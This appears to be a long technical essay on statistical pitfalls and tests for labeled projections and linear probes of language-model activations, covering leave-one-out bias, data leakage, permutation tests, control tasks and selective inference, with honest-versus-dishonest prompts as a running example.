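In *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, Bevilacqua and Bro (2020) align the folds for partial least squares. They fit one model to all the data and use its loadings, which describe how each variable relates to each component, as a target. They then rotate each fold's loadings toward the target and apply the corresponding rotation to the left-out points. Without the rotation, the plot would be too pessimistic. However, the target depends on the left-out points and their labels, so the rotation can leak information about them into the plot. The leak should be small because a rotation with two axes has only a few adjustable numbers. Repeating the whole procedure, including the alignment, with shuffled labels would reveal it.

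Bevilacqua and Bro tested the method on simulated data with 360 variables, only ten of which carried information about class. The ordinary plot of 40 fitted samples seemed to show perfect separation, but the cross-validated plot showed a large overlap, as did a plot of 1,960 new samples. They found much the same with blood samples from women who were all healthy at the time, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within five years. One variant of PLS-DA separated the 240 fitted samples almost perfectly, while the cross-validated and test samples looked completely different. They deliberately kept the fitting set small to cause overfitting, since the original study used more samples and did not overfit.

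They conclude that cross-validated plots solve the problem completely, and that journals should reject ordinary plots unless the model predicts new samples about as well as the samples it was fitted to. Evidence from morphometrics supports most of this, but not the claim that cross-validation solves the problem completely.

Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, simulated three groups of 40 specimens with between 4 and 720 variables, 100 times for each setting. To cross-validate the plots, they placed each specimen on between-group PCA axes fitted to the other 119. When the groups did not differ and the variables were independent, group membership accounted for more than 75% of the variance in the ordinary plots with the most variables. This share stayed close to zero in the cross-validated plots. When the simulation used covariances taken from monkey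 skulls, the share in the ordinary plots reached only about 10%, and cross-validation again removed nearly all of it.

Cardini and Polly tested the plotted coordinates for group differences at the 5% level, using data that were only noise. The ordinary coordinates gave a significant result in virtually every run with 60 or more variables, and the cross-validated coordinates did so in about 15% to 25% of runs. One likely reason the cross-validated rate is still above 5% is that the points are not independent, since any two of them are plotted on axes fitted to nearly the same data. Cardini and Polly recommend testing in the full set of variables instead, where the false positive rate was about 5%.

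Cardini and Polly also ran simulations in which the groups really differed, with the three averages equally spaced along a straight line. The plots bent that line, and the distortion grew with the number of variables. Cross-validation reduced the distortion but did not remove it, and it was worse for the correlated variables, which resemble activations more closely. Even when a cross-validated plot is good evidence that three concepts separate, it can therefore be poor evidence that one lies between the other two. Cardini and Polly did not test unequal group sizes.

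The R package ade4 has a function for this, which Thioulouse documents in *Leave-one-out cross-validation for a bca*. It removes each row in turn, repeats the analysis from the beginning, and projects the missing row onto the new axes. It also reports how much the groups overlap in the ordinary and cross-validated plots, and the difference is called a "spuriousness index". One example uses a random table much like the one for the 30 imaginary specimens above, but with 360 columns instead of 300.

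### Leave-one-out directions in a language model

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the leave-one-out idea to concept directions. It covers 28 language pairs and three other concepts, such as male versus female, in three open models. The vectors are unembeddings, which the model uses to score each token as a possible next token, but the statistics are the same as for activations.

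For English and French, they take many pairs of translated words and subtract the English vector from the French one. The average of these differences is the concept direction. To see where one pair falls, they compute the average without that pair and project the pair's difference onto it. They then compare these projections with those of differences between random words.

Leaving each pair out when fitting the direction it is projected onto matters here because the initial rescaling by the inverse covariance of the vocabulary makes the variance equal in all directions, which raises the effective dimension to its maximum. Suppose 50 word pairs in 2,500 dimensions had no consistent difference. If each pair helped to fit the direction, the projections would still center about √(2,500/50), or 7, standard deviations above zero. The random words, which played no part in the fit, would center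 on zero, so the histogram would show two humps. With leave-one-out directions, both groups would center on zero.

In the published histograms for Qwen3-4B, the translated pairs lie clearly to the right of the random ones for most languages. The shift is clearest for simple concepts such as male and female, and weakest for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. This is good evidence of a consistent difference, as long as the pairs are distinct. If one English word appears in two pairs with different French translations, removing one pair still leaves that English word in the average.

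Marinov and colleagues also projected passages from Wikipedia onto the directions they had fitted to words. French and Spanish passages separated along directions that involved either language but overlapped along unrelated ones. This is a harder test than leaving out one word pair, because the passages are a different kind of data from the words used for fitting.

### Why leave-one-out can score below chance

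Suppose there are 20 honest and 20 dishonest prompts, and a classifier always predicts the more common class in its training set. Leaving out an honest prompt leaves 19 honest and 20 dishonest ones for training, so the classifier predicts "dishonest". Leaving out a dishonest prompt makes it predict "honest". It is wrong on every left-out prompt, while random guessing would be right about half the time.

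*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that ordinary methods behave somewhat like this classifier. On random features and labels, a ridge-penalized logistic regression had an average leave-one-out AUC of 0.23. With the strongest penalties the AUC was 0, because the predictions then depend almost entirely on the class balance. The bias lowers the scores of strongly regularized models most, so it also leads researchers to choose weaker penalties than they should.

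A class-mean direction has a related bias if the researcher measures positions from the midpoint between the two averages. An average of nine noisy points tends to lie a little farther from the true center than an average of ten. The midpoint therefore shifts toward the class that lost a point, and the left-out point tends to land on the wrong side of it. In the equal-variance model with d = 4,096 and ten examples per class, the held-out classes end up about 1.5 standard deviations apart in the wrong order, for an AUC of about 0.14. With 100 examples per class, the gap is only 0.05 standard deviations, and it is smaller still when the effective dimension is low.

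Keeping the training classes the same size in every fold corrects this. Austin and colleagues do so by dropping one random training example from the class opposite the held-out example, which brought the average AUC on random data back to 0.5. Leaving out one example from each class also works when the classes are equal in size. If the data contains honest and dishonest versions of the same question, leaving out both versions together keeps the classes balanced and prevents a leak between training and test data.

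The bias is usually modest when the signal is strong. In four published medical analyses, rebalancing raised the AUC by between 0.005 and 0.021.

Balanced folds can still give a low score by chance. *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016), a blog post on a paper by Jamalabadi and colleagues, gives an example with 12 points in each of two barely different classes. Leaving out four points from each class happens to reverse the order of the class averages, and seven of the eight test points are misclassified. Removing points that lie to one side of the average moves the average of the rest to the other side. When the full sample shows almost no difference between the classes, the held-out points and the remaining points therefore tend to show differences in opposite directions. A score below 0.5 usually indicates a weak signal or a mistake in the procedure, and seldom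 a concept stored backward.

### Prompts that only look new

One common mistake is to split related prompts between the training and test sets. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe for whether a passage contradicts what the model has memorized. The dataset contains each example twice, once with a conflict and once without. A random split often separates the two versions, so the probe is tested on near-copies of training examples that had the opposite label. With a random split, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Keeping both versions in the same set raised it to 0.56, and accuracy at the best layer was about 0.88. A researcher who chose a layer using the random-split scores could easily have picked the wrong one.

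Copies with the same label push the score up instead, which is more dangerous because people are less likely to investigate a good result. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* reports a probe that distinguished two models with an AUC close to 1.0, even though their fine-tuning data came from random splits that had nothing to do with honesty. Some short or templated responses had produced identical activation vectors, and cross-validation had placed copies in both the training and test folds. Grouping duplicates into the same fold removed the leak. Checking all activation vectors for exact or near duplicates takes little time and would catch this problem in most datasets.

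Shared templates, topics and names cause subtler leaks. If 30 prompts about the same bank all carry the label "dishonest", a probe can learn to recognize the bank. Putting all prompts that share a template, topic or name on the same side of the split prevents this. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds its sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, and fills each with a pair of contrasting terms such as "man" and "woman". It keeps each context within a single fold, so both sentences in a pair are always in the same fold.

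Grouping does not always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probes five models for signs of corrupted problems, and keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUC by at most 0.003. The ordinary split was adequate, but the researchers could know this only after running the grouped one. They then trained probes on four types of error, and the probes still detected a fifth type that was not in their training data.

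Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, hold out larger groups. They ask whether activations encode the factors that people consider when assigning blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. Their controlled stories come from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario. They train each probe on seven types and test it on the eighth. They also train separate probes for Chinese and English so that a story and its translation are never split between the training and test sets.

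In the larger models, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) approached 90% for intention and obligation but was lower for foreknowledge. The published plots pool these results with those for stories adapted from Reddit posts, so they don't show how well the probes did on unfamiliar scenario types alone. Yu and colleagues used ordinary random folds for the Reddit stories.

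Leaving out individual prompts tests whether the separation holds for more prompts from the same templates, while leaving out scenario types tests whether it holds for new situations. If every honest prompt uses one template and every dishonest prompt another, no split can distinguish honesty from template, so the researcher has to write new prompts.

### How many held-out points a figure needs

A held-out plot removes the false separation but is still subject to chance. For two equal classes with n held-out points in total and a measured separation D, the standard error is approximately

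√(4/n + D²/(2n)).

For D = 1 and n = 50, the standard error is 0.30, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.59. This corresponds to an AUC between 0.61, where the shift is barely visible, and 0.87. With n = 500, the standard error falls to 0.095 and the interval narrows to 0.81 to 1.19, or an AUC between 0.72 and 0.80.

| Measured held-out separation | 95% interval, 50 points | 95% interval, 500 points |
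|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 to 0.55 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.41 to 1.59 | 0.81 to 1.19 |
| 3 | 2.19 to 3.81 | 2.74 to 3.26 |

Fifty held-out points are enough to show that a large separation is real, but not to compare two layers or two models. A researcher needs about 31/D² held-out points for an 80% chance of distinguishing a separation of D from zero. That is about 31 points for a separation of 1 and 125 for a separation of 0.5. Estimating a separation of 1 to within 0.25 takes about 280 points.

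These intervals apply to one fixed axis and independent points. Cross-validated points share most of their fitting data, so their uncertainty is larger. In brain-imaging data, *Cross-validation failure* (2017) found that a cross-validated accuracy had a 5% chance of being at least ten percentage points too high and the same chance of being that much too low. Repeating the split many times does not reduce this uncertainty much. An interval based on the spread across 50 random splits shows how much the result depends on the split, and it keeps shrinking as the researcher adds splits, even without new prompts.

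Groups reduce the precision further, since n again counts only independent examples. 500 held-out points from 50 templates may give little more precision than 50 independent points. If a claim about new scenario types is tested on eight types, the sample size is eight, however many points the plot contains. Adding scenario types would then improve the figure far more than adding prompts to the existing types.

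## What should the separation be compared with?

Suppose a held-out plot separates honest from dishonest answers with an AUC of 0.62. The AUC expected by chance is 0.5 if the researcher fixed the layer and everything else in advance, but higher if they kept the best of many layers. On the points used to fit the projection, chance alone can give an AUC of 1. To find the right baseline, the researcher can shuffle the labels, draw random directions or projections, make up concepts, or generate data with no effect in it. These comparisons rule out different explanations, and using the wrong one can produce a tiny p-value from noise.

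### Shuffled labels

A permutation test checks whether the labels have anything to do with the activations, allowing for everything the researcher did to find a separation. The researcher computes a statistic with the real labels, such as the held-out AUC. Then the researcher deals the same labels out to the prompts at random, repeats the analysis, and computes the statistic again. After m shuffles, b of them have given a value at least as large as the real one, and the p-value is

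p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffles separate the data at least as well as the real labels, p = 13/1,000, or 0.013. The formula adds one to each count because the real labeling is one of the possible arrangements. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the m + 1 values, so p is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. Dividing b by m could give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With the formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11 for ten shuffles and 0.001 for 999.

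This argument works only if, for each shuffle, the researcher makes every choice that used the labels again from scratch, including the layer, the token position, the ridge penalty and any removal of ambiguous prompts. Otherwise those choices have been optimized for the real labels but not for the shuffled ones. Inspecting 32 layers by eye for each of 999 shuffles is impractical, so the researcher needs a written rule for choosing the layer.

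Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, show how much the choice of layer matters. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a correct and a wrong answer and had a language model rewrite each pair in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. They trained linear probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style, at every second layer of four models, and kept the other 100 for testing. For each model and style, they report the layer with the best test AUC.

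They also trained probes on shuffled labels. In the main text, they report an AUC of 0.488 for these probes, averaged over all layers, and take this as confirmation that the real probes detect correctness. But for the real probes, they could choose among layers. An appendix gives the shuffled results at the best layer, which average 0.56 over the 16 combinations of model and style and reach 0.622 in one of them. This average is about what one should expect, since with 100 test examples per class, the best of 15 independent layers would typically have an AUC of 0.57 by chance.

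The appendix compares these values with real-label AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77, so the main finding still holds under the fairer comparison. The margin is smaller for clinical shorthand, where the real probes average only 0.63 on the held-out questions and the shuffled ones average 0.58 at their best layers. Mishra and colleagues do not give the number of shuffles, so readers can't calculate a p-value for that difference.

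Labels can also be numbers. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave a language model long strings of symbols produced by a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves among a few hidden states and emits a symbol from each. The belief is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer of the symbols would assign to the hidden states. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs from many strings form a fractal-like pattern. Dai and colleagues reduced the language model's activations to k principal components and used ridge regression to predict the belief from them. The predicted points formed a noisy version of the same pattern.

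They wanted to rule out the possibility that a flexible enough linear map could produce the pattern from any data. They therefore shuffled the beliefs among the training examples, refitted the regression with the same k and penalty, and scored it on unshuffled test examples. They plot the result without giving numbers, but we can estimate it. They had about 3,300 training strings, and the largest k in this experiment was 243. A regression on shuffled beliefs would then explain at most about 7% of the variance in the training strings, and its R² on the test strings would be slightly below zero. With the real beliefs, the test fit was nearly perfect.

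Shuffling can't show that the activations encode the belief itself, because it also breaks the link between the activations and everything that correlates with the belief. Dai and colleagues found that the predictions of a much simpler model that uses only the last symbol were also easy to read from the activations. Similarly, a small p-value for the separation between honest and dishonest answers could equally come from a difference in length or style.

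### Testing the fitted points themselves

Shuffling the labels and refitting also makes it possible to test an in-sample separation, because fitting inflates the separation for shuffled labels in the same way as for the real ones. In the equal-variance model with d = 4,096 and n = 200, shuffles would give class-mean separations of about 9.05, give or take 0.45. An observed separation of 9.1 would therefore be unremarkable, even if the plot looked striking.

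The test may still miss a real difference. If the true class averages are 3 standard deviations apart, the in-sample separation rises only to 9.54, and the test would detect the difference at the 5% level about a quarter of the time. If the researcher instead uses the raw distance between the two averages as the statistic, without dividing it by the spread along the axis, the test detects the same difference almost every time, because the error in estimating that spread no longer affects the result. Cross-validated separation would also work well here, since its expected value is about 0.9 and its standard error about 0.15.

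In-sample AUC is useless as a test statistic when n is small enough. Suppose a researcher fits an unpenalized probe to 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions. The real labels give an AUC of 1, and so does every shuffle, so b = m and p = 1, even if the network represents honesty perfectly. The test loses its power well before n falls to d + 1. After a reduction to 100 principal components, a hyperplane can separate about half of all labelings of 202 points, so even perfect separation has a p-value of about 0.5. The researcher then has to test a held-out statistic, or one that still varies among perfectly separated labelings, such as the width of the gap between the two classes.

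### Prompts that belong together

A permutation test assumes that, if the labels were unrelated to the activations, every shuffled arrangement of the labels would be as likely as the real one. This assumption fails when prompts come in groups.

The earlier case had 40 prompts with one label each and activations from 50 token positions per prompt. If a researcher shuffles the labels of the 2,000 points individually, each shuffled class mixes positions from nearly all the prompts, and the false separation in the equal-variance model is about 2.9. The real labels keep a prompt's 50 positions together. If those positions are nearly identical, even meaningless labels separate by about 20, and the test gives its smallest possible p-value. The researcher should instead shuffle the 40 labels among the 40 prompts, so that all 50 positions from a prompt still share a label. If labels belong to templates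 or topics, the researcher should shuffle them among the templates or topics.

Shuffling whole groups shows how little independent data there may be. Eight templates, four honest and four dishonest, allow only 70 arrangements of the labels. Swapping the names of the two classes leaves the separation unchanged, so p can't fall below 2/70, or 0.029. With six templates it can't fall below 0.1, no matter how many prompts the researcher writes.

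Pairs with opposite labels need a different kind of label shuffling. If each question appears once with an honest answer and once with a dishonest one, the researcher should toss a coin for each question to decide whether to swap its two labels. Shuffling labels freely across questions would keep what the two versions share from canceling out. This would make the chance level too high, so the test would miss real differences.

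Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, shuffle within groups of this kind. They study words such as "walk" that occur both as a noun and as a verb, and test whether a language model's activations contain information specific to "walk" as a verb, beyond what all uses of "walk" share and what all verbs share. They remove the average difference between nouns and verbs, then train a separate cross-validated probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. For comparison, they permute the labels within each word and repeat the whole procedure, including the removal. In the largest model from each of two families, the probes reach accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94 with the real labels, and 0.51 and 0.50 with the permuted labels.

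### Control tasks

Interpretability researchers often call any comparison with random labels a control task. The term comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where it had a narrower meaning. Researchers at the time trained probes to predict grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, and treated high accuracy as evidence that a network had learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe might learn the task on its own, using the activations only to recognize each word.

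Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so "walk" has the same tag wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them for new occurrences of the same words must have memorized which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task, called the difference selectivity, and preferred probes with high selectivity.

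Pimentel and colleagues disputed this goal in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argued that the aim is to estimate how much information about a property the activations contain, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Selectivity is also hard to interpret because it partly measures the activations: a high score on the control task requires activations that identify words clearly as well as a probe that can memorize. The dispute matters less for labeled projections, because a projection onto one or two axes is about as simple as a probe can be, although a linear axis in 4,096 dimensions can still memorize a good deal.

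Current comparisons often use plain label shuffles. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven language models, using 8,296 to 15,350 labeled texts per concept. When they randomized either the training labels or the input tokens, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50% at every layer. With the real labels, the ambition probes reached about 90% at the middle and final layers of three of the models. They conclude that the probes are not themselves learning the concepts.

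The result doesn't support that conclusion, because a label drawn separately for each text leaves nothing to learn that could carry over to new texts, so even a probe that could memorize without limit would fall to 50%. The drop does make it unlikely that a flaw in the test set, such as unbalanced classes, produced the accuracy. It doesn't show that the network's processing contributed to the accuracy, and averaging the word vectors that enter the first layer already gave 87% for ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues come closer to addressing Hewitt and Liang's concern when they compress the activations before training the probes. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, ambition probes with only 80 parameters still reached 80% to 88%. They also accept that the distinction between what a probe learns and what the network encodes is a matter of degree.

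Hewitt and Liang's original design is still useful for labeled projections, where it amounts to shuffling labels by group. A researcher can give each prompt template a random label, fit the axis on some prompts from every template, and plot other prompts from the same templates. If the plotted prompts separate by label, the activations encode which template each prompt came from, and a held-out plot of the real concept could separate just as well for that reason. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts would not reveal this problem.

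### Random directions and random projections

Drawing random directions takes less computation than refitting, because the researcher only has to project the points onto each one. This comparison shows whether the fitted axis separates the labels better than an arbitrary axis would, and a fitted axis almost always does.

Random directions are a fair baseline only for an axis chosen without the labels. In the equal-variance model with d = 4,096 and n = 200, meaningless labels typically separate by about 0.1 along a random direction, and the best of 1,000 random directions would give about 0.5. The class-mean direction gives 9.05 for the same labels, so a researcher who counted the random directions that did at least as well would find b = 0 and report p = 1/1,001. When the variance is uneven and the effective dimension is 20, the false separation along the class-mean direction is only about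 0.6, but that still exceeds the best of the 1,000.

Random directions are more useful as a control in steering experiments, where any push of the same size might disrupt the model. Yu and colleagues push activations along directions for intention, foreknowledge and other factors, and record how the model's judgments of blame change. They compare each push with one along a random direction and one along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, matching the layer, strength and length of the push. The shuffled-label direction is more like the direction being tested, because fitting favors some directions over others even when the labels are meaningless. For example, a class-mean direction tends toward directions of high variance, and a push there may well affect the model more than an equal push in a direction its activations rarely take.

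A random projection extends the idea to planes and larger subspaces. If a probe restricted to the top 20 principal components works well on new examples, refitting it in 20 random dimensions shows whether those components are special or whether any 20 dimensions would work as well.

Houghton and colleagues use 200 random subspaces to judge whether two kinds of information share directions. They measure how much of the variation between words lies along the axis that distinguishes nouns from verbs. This overlap is less than 1%, but across models and grammatical categories it is 3.9 to 13 times what a random direction would capture. Most of that excess may come from the covariance of the activations. Two unrelated differences that both follow this covariance overlap by 1/d_eff on average, where d_eff is the effective dimension, rather than by 1/d, where d is the model's width. The largest overlap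 they report for nouns and verbs is 0.0067, which an effective dimension of 150 would be enough to produce in a model of width 2,048. They rescale each dimension to equal variance first, but the dimensions stay correlated. Recomputing the noun–verb axis from labels shuffled within each word would give a fairer baseline, because the shuffled axes would follow the same covariance.

### Random and nonsense concepts

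A researcher can also run the whole analysis on a control concept that nobody expects to matter. One version groups texts at random, which is equivalent to shuffling labels if the texts are the ones used in the original analysis. Another uses a real but irrelevant property, such as whether the first word of a prompt begins with a vowel. Activations carry a lot of information about the input, so many irrelevant properties will separate even on held-out prompts. Comparing honesty with a few hundred such properties shows whether it is unusually prominent in the activations, though an unremarkable result wouldn't mean that honesty is absent.

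Nonsense concepts are most useful when a paper makes a claim about how several concepts are arranged, since the method may impose the arrangement. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tests a theory of why language models represent concepts linearly. The theory predicts that a classifier for a concept should line up with that concept's direction and not with the others. For each of 27 two-valued concepts, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between contrasting activations and trained a linear classifier on the same activations. They then computed the cosine similarity between every direction and every classifier's weights. The similarities are near 1 when the direction and the classifier belong to the same concept and much lower otherwise, and Liu and colleagues read this as consistent with the theory.

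Arbitrary word pairs would give much the same table. A standard logistic regression trained on a single pair of activations has weights exactly along the difference between them, so its diagonal entry is 1 whatever the words are. With more pairs per concept, the match would be weaker, but some of it would still come from the direction and the classifier fitting the same chance differences. Away from the diagonal, unrelated differences typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d_eff, or 0.14 for an effective dimension of 50. The theory may be right, but this figure supports it only to the extent that the real concepts give different results from 27 nonsense ones, or if the classifiers are trained on different pairs from the directions.

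### Data with a known effect of zero

Shuffling the labels removes every effect that depends on them. To check whether the method leads them to mistake one effect for another, researchers can use synthetic data to remove one effect and keep the rest. Synthetic data also shows whether the method measures the size of a real effect correctly.

Houghton and colleagues split each activation into a part for the word, a part for the grammatical class, and a leftover for the combination. The leftover tends to include noise, as does the distance between two class averages. They guard against this by splitting the occurrences of each word into two halves, estimating every part separately in each half, and multiplying the two estimates. Independent errors cancel on average in the product. The same method applied to two class averages would give D² on average, without the extra 4d/n that inflates the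 in-sample separation. They redraw the split 200 times and count an effect as present if the resulting interval excludes zero.

The method was tested on 252,000 sets of artificial activations, generated without a network and with the size of each part fixed in advance. With 24 occurrences per word and class and at least 768 dimensions, the method reported a combination effect in 5% of the sets that had none, the intended false-positive rate. When the effect made up 3% of the structure, the method estimated it at 3.2% and detected it every time. Raising the variation between contexts to fifty times the variation between words and classes left the false-positive rate at about 6%. The highest false-positive rate was 14%, for the class effect in activations with eight dimensions, far fewer than in any language model studied.

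This calibration helped them interpret a later result. They trained small networks on an artificial language in which word and class contributed separately and the combination added nothing. The method still indicated a combination effect in 45% of the networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. Since its known false-positive rate is around 5%, a small combination effect created by the networks themselves is a better explanation than a fault in the method.

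Such a check is only reliable if the artificial data resemble the real data. Houghton and colleagues varied the number of occurrences from 10 to 100, which covers the typical counts in their real text, 15 to 19. For labeled projections, the covariance matters most. Artificial activations with equal variance in every direction would make a class-mean plot seem far more misleading than it usually is, and could lead a researcher to dismiss a real separation. Cardini and colleagues took the covariance from real data on jaws and skulls. An interpretability researcher can likewise take it from real activations, such as those on unrelated text, provided the number of activations is much larger than their effective dimension.

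## Can a valid test be made from data already used to choose the figure?

A valid test can be made from the same data if the researcher can say exactly how the data led to the choice of figure. The test then compares the result with what the same way of choosing would produce by chance. Such a test is fairly easy to make when only the axis was chosen from the data, and much harder when the groups were too.

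### Fixed labels and a fitted axis

Suppose a researcher labels 200 prompts as honest or dishonest before recording any activations, then fits an LDA axis to all 200 and plots them on it. The plot is circular, but the researcher can still use the same 200 prompts to check whether the classes differ, with a test Hotelling published in 1931.

Along any one axis, the ordinary t statistic divides the distance between the two class averages by its standard error. With two classes of equal size, it equals the separation times √n/2. Hotelling's statistic, T², is the largest squared t along any axis, and the LDA axis is the one that attains it, as Chen and Gao (2026) note in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*. It can be computed directly:

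T² = (n₊n₋/n) (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋),

where the averages and the within-class covariance Σ are estimates from the sample. Suppose the activations are independent and normal, both classes have the same covariance, and the labels mean nothing. Then

T² × (n − d − 1) / (d(n − 2))

follows an F distribution with d and n − d − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the best result over all axes, so it already allows for the search. The table shows how much that matters for 200 examples in two equal classes.

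| Dimensions searched | Typical separation with meaningless labels | Separation needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A separation of 1 would be overwhelming evidence along an axis fixed in advance, but a search through 50 dimensions usually produces a larger one by chance. Searching more dimensions also reduces the test's power. If the true separation is 1, the test almost always detects it in 10 dimensions, but only about two-thirds of the time in 100.

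Computing T² requires the inverse of Σ, which exists only if n is at least d + 2. With fewer examples, data piling makes the largest t infinite however the examples are labeled. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the test would need at least 4,098 labeled prompts, and far more for useful power.

With fewer prompts, the researcher can first reduce the activations to k principal components. The F distribution then applies with k in place of d, even if the components come from the same activations, as long as the labels did not influence the components or the choice of k. The test will miss any difference outside those components. Another option is a permutation test of the class-mean distance, which needs neither normality nor a large n.

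Hotelling's test accounts only for fitting the axis to the data. A researcher who runs it at 32 layers and reports the best one can correct for that choice by multiplying the smallest p-value by 32 (a Bonferroni correction). This is valid but stricter than necessary, because neighboring layers give similar results. Even when the p-value is small, the plot still exaggerates the separation.

### Groups found in the activations

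Sometimes researchers use the activations to define the groups they compare. A researcher might cluster the activations from 100 refused requests, find two clusters, and test whether their means differ. The null hypothesis is that all the points came from distributions with the same mean, and the algorithm split a single group of points in two.

An ordinary test will nearly always reject this hypothesis, even when it is true. If we split 100 draws from one normal distribution at their average, the means of the two halves differ by about 2.6 within-group standard deviations, and a t-test gives a p-value below 10⁻²². The test assumes that the points were assigned to groups without using their values, but here the values determined the groups.

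Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated this on 100 points with two features, all drawn from the same normal distribution. They used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, until three clusters remained, and then tested a random pair of clusters for a difference in means. Over 2,000 repetitions, the p-values were far too small.

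Sample splitting works for labeled prompts, but it failed for clusters when Gao and colleagues tried it. They clustered half of the points and gave each point in the other half the most common label among its three nearest neighbors in the first half. They then tested for a difference between the clusters using only the second half, and the p-values were still far too small.

Suppose the data are one-dimensional with no real clusters, and the first half puts the cut between groups near zero. Every new point below zero then joins the left group and every new point above zero joins the right, so the new groups are about as far apart as the old ones. The new points are grouped by their positions, which are also what the researcher is testing. In a held-out plot of honest and dishonest answers, the labels of the new prompts come from the researcher's records instead.

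### Comparing only with data that lead to the same choice

Selective inference usually handles this by conditioning on the choice. The p-value no longer asks how often chance produces a difference this large among all possible data sets. It considers only those data sets in which the researcher would have made the same choice. For two clusters Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂, Gao and colleagues start from

p = P( ‖X̄₁ − X̄₂‖ ≥ ‖x̄₁ − x̄₂‖, given that clustering X returns Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ ).

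The lowercase x̄ are the observed cluster averages, and the capitals are the averages in a random data set where the null hypothesis holds. The p-value is the proportion of such data sets whose averages are at least as far apart as the observed ones, counting only data sets that yield the same two clusters.

The calculation is simplest for a single number. Suppose a researcher measures held-out separation at several layers, with a standard error of 0.2 at each, and reports the best. Treat the measurements as independent and normal. Layer 14 wins with 0.6, which is three standard errors above zero, and the runner-up has 0.5. An ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.0013. But layer 14 would not have won with less than 0.5, so the right comparison is a normal distribution truncated below at 0.5:

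p = P(Z ≥ 3) / P(Z ≥ 2.5) = 0.00135 / 0.00621 = 0.22.

Almost no evidence remains after the correction. If the runner-up had been at 0.2, the denominator would be P(Z ≥ 1) = 0.159 and p would be 0.009. The correction therefore has little effect unless the runner-up is close to the winner, in which case it can remove nearly all the evidence.

Conditioning also widens confidence intervals, especially when the runner-up is close. The ordinary 95% interval for layer 14 runs from 0.21 to 0.99. After conditioning, it runs from 0.13 to 0.99 with the distant runner-up and from −0.90 to 0.96 with the close one. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews this approach and uses the same truncated normal for the case of choosing a winner. It cites a proof that such intervals can be infinitely wide on average.

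Their simulations also show that selection makes ordinary intervals least reliable when there is little or no real effect. When no candidate had a real effect, a nominal 90% interval contained the selected candidate's true value in less than 1% of data sets. Coverage rose to 78% with a medium effect and 89% with a strong one. For the difference between two found clusters, coverage in the same three cases was 37%, 86% and 91%.

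A Bonferroni correction is simpler, but its intervals can miss the true value too often when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld, Perry and Witten tested the correction with one candidate whose true value was 4 standard deviations and others whose true values were zero. The corrected 90% intervals covered the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only about 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. Neufeld, Perry and Witten argue that researchers should want a guarantee that also holds in those cases, because otherwise someone who picks the wrong candidate is likely to be overconfident about it too. They acknowledge that others accept a guarantee that holds only overall, especially when conditioning leaves almost no statistical power.

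For clusters, the probability above depends on unknown details of the data, so Gao and colleagues hold everything fixed except the distance between the two cluster averages. This is like sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line that joins them and rerunning the clustering at each distance. In their example, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The p-value is the chance of a distance of 4 or more divided by the chance of 2.8 or more. The distances follow a scaled chi distribution instead of a normal one because they are lengths of vectors.

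### Splitting each measurement in two

Data thinning avoids conditioning on the clusters by splitting every measurement instead of splitting the sample. Suppose Y is normal with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The researcher picks a fraction ε, draws artificial noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

Y₁ = εY + ζ and Y₂ = (1 − ε)Y − ζ.

The two parts, Y₁ and Y₂, add up to Y. They share the randomness in Y, which gives them a positive covariance, but ζ enters them with opposite signs, and its variance is chosen to cancel that covariance exactly. Y₁ and Y₂ are therefore independent, with means εμ and (1 − ε)μ. The researcher clusters the Y₁ values and tests the Y₂ values. Every prompt appears in both sets, so the researcher doesn't have to assign new points to clusters by position.

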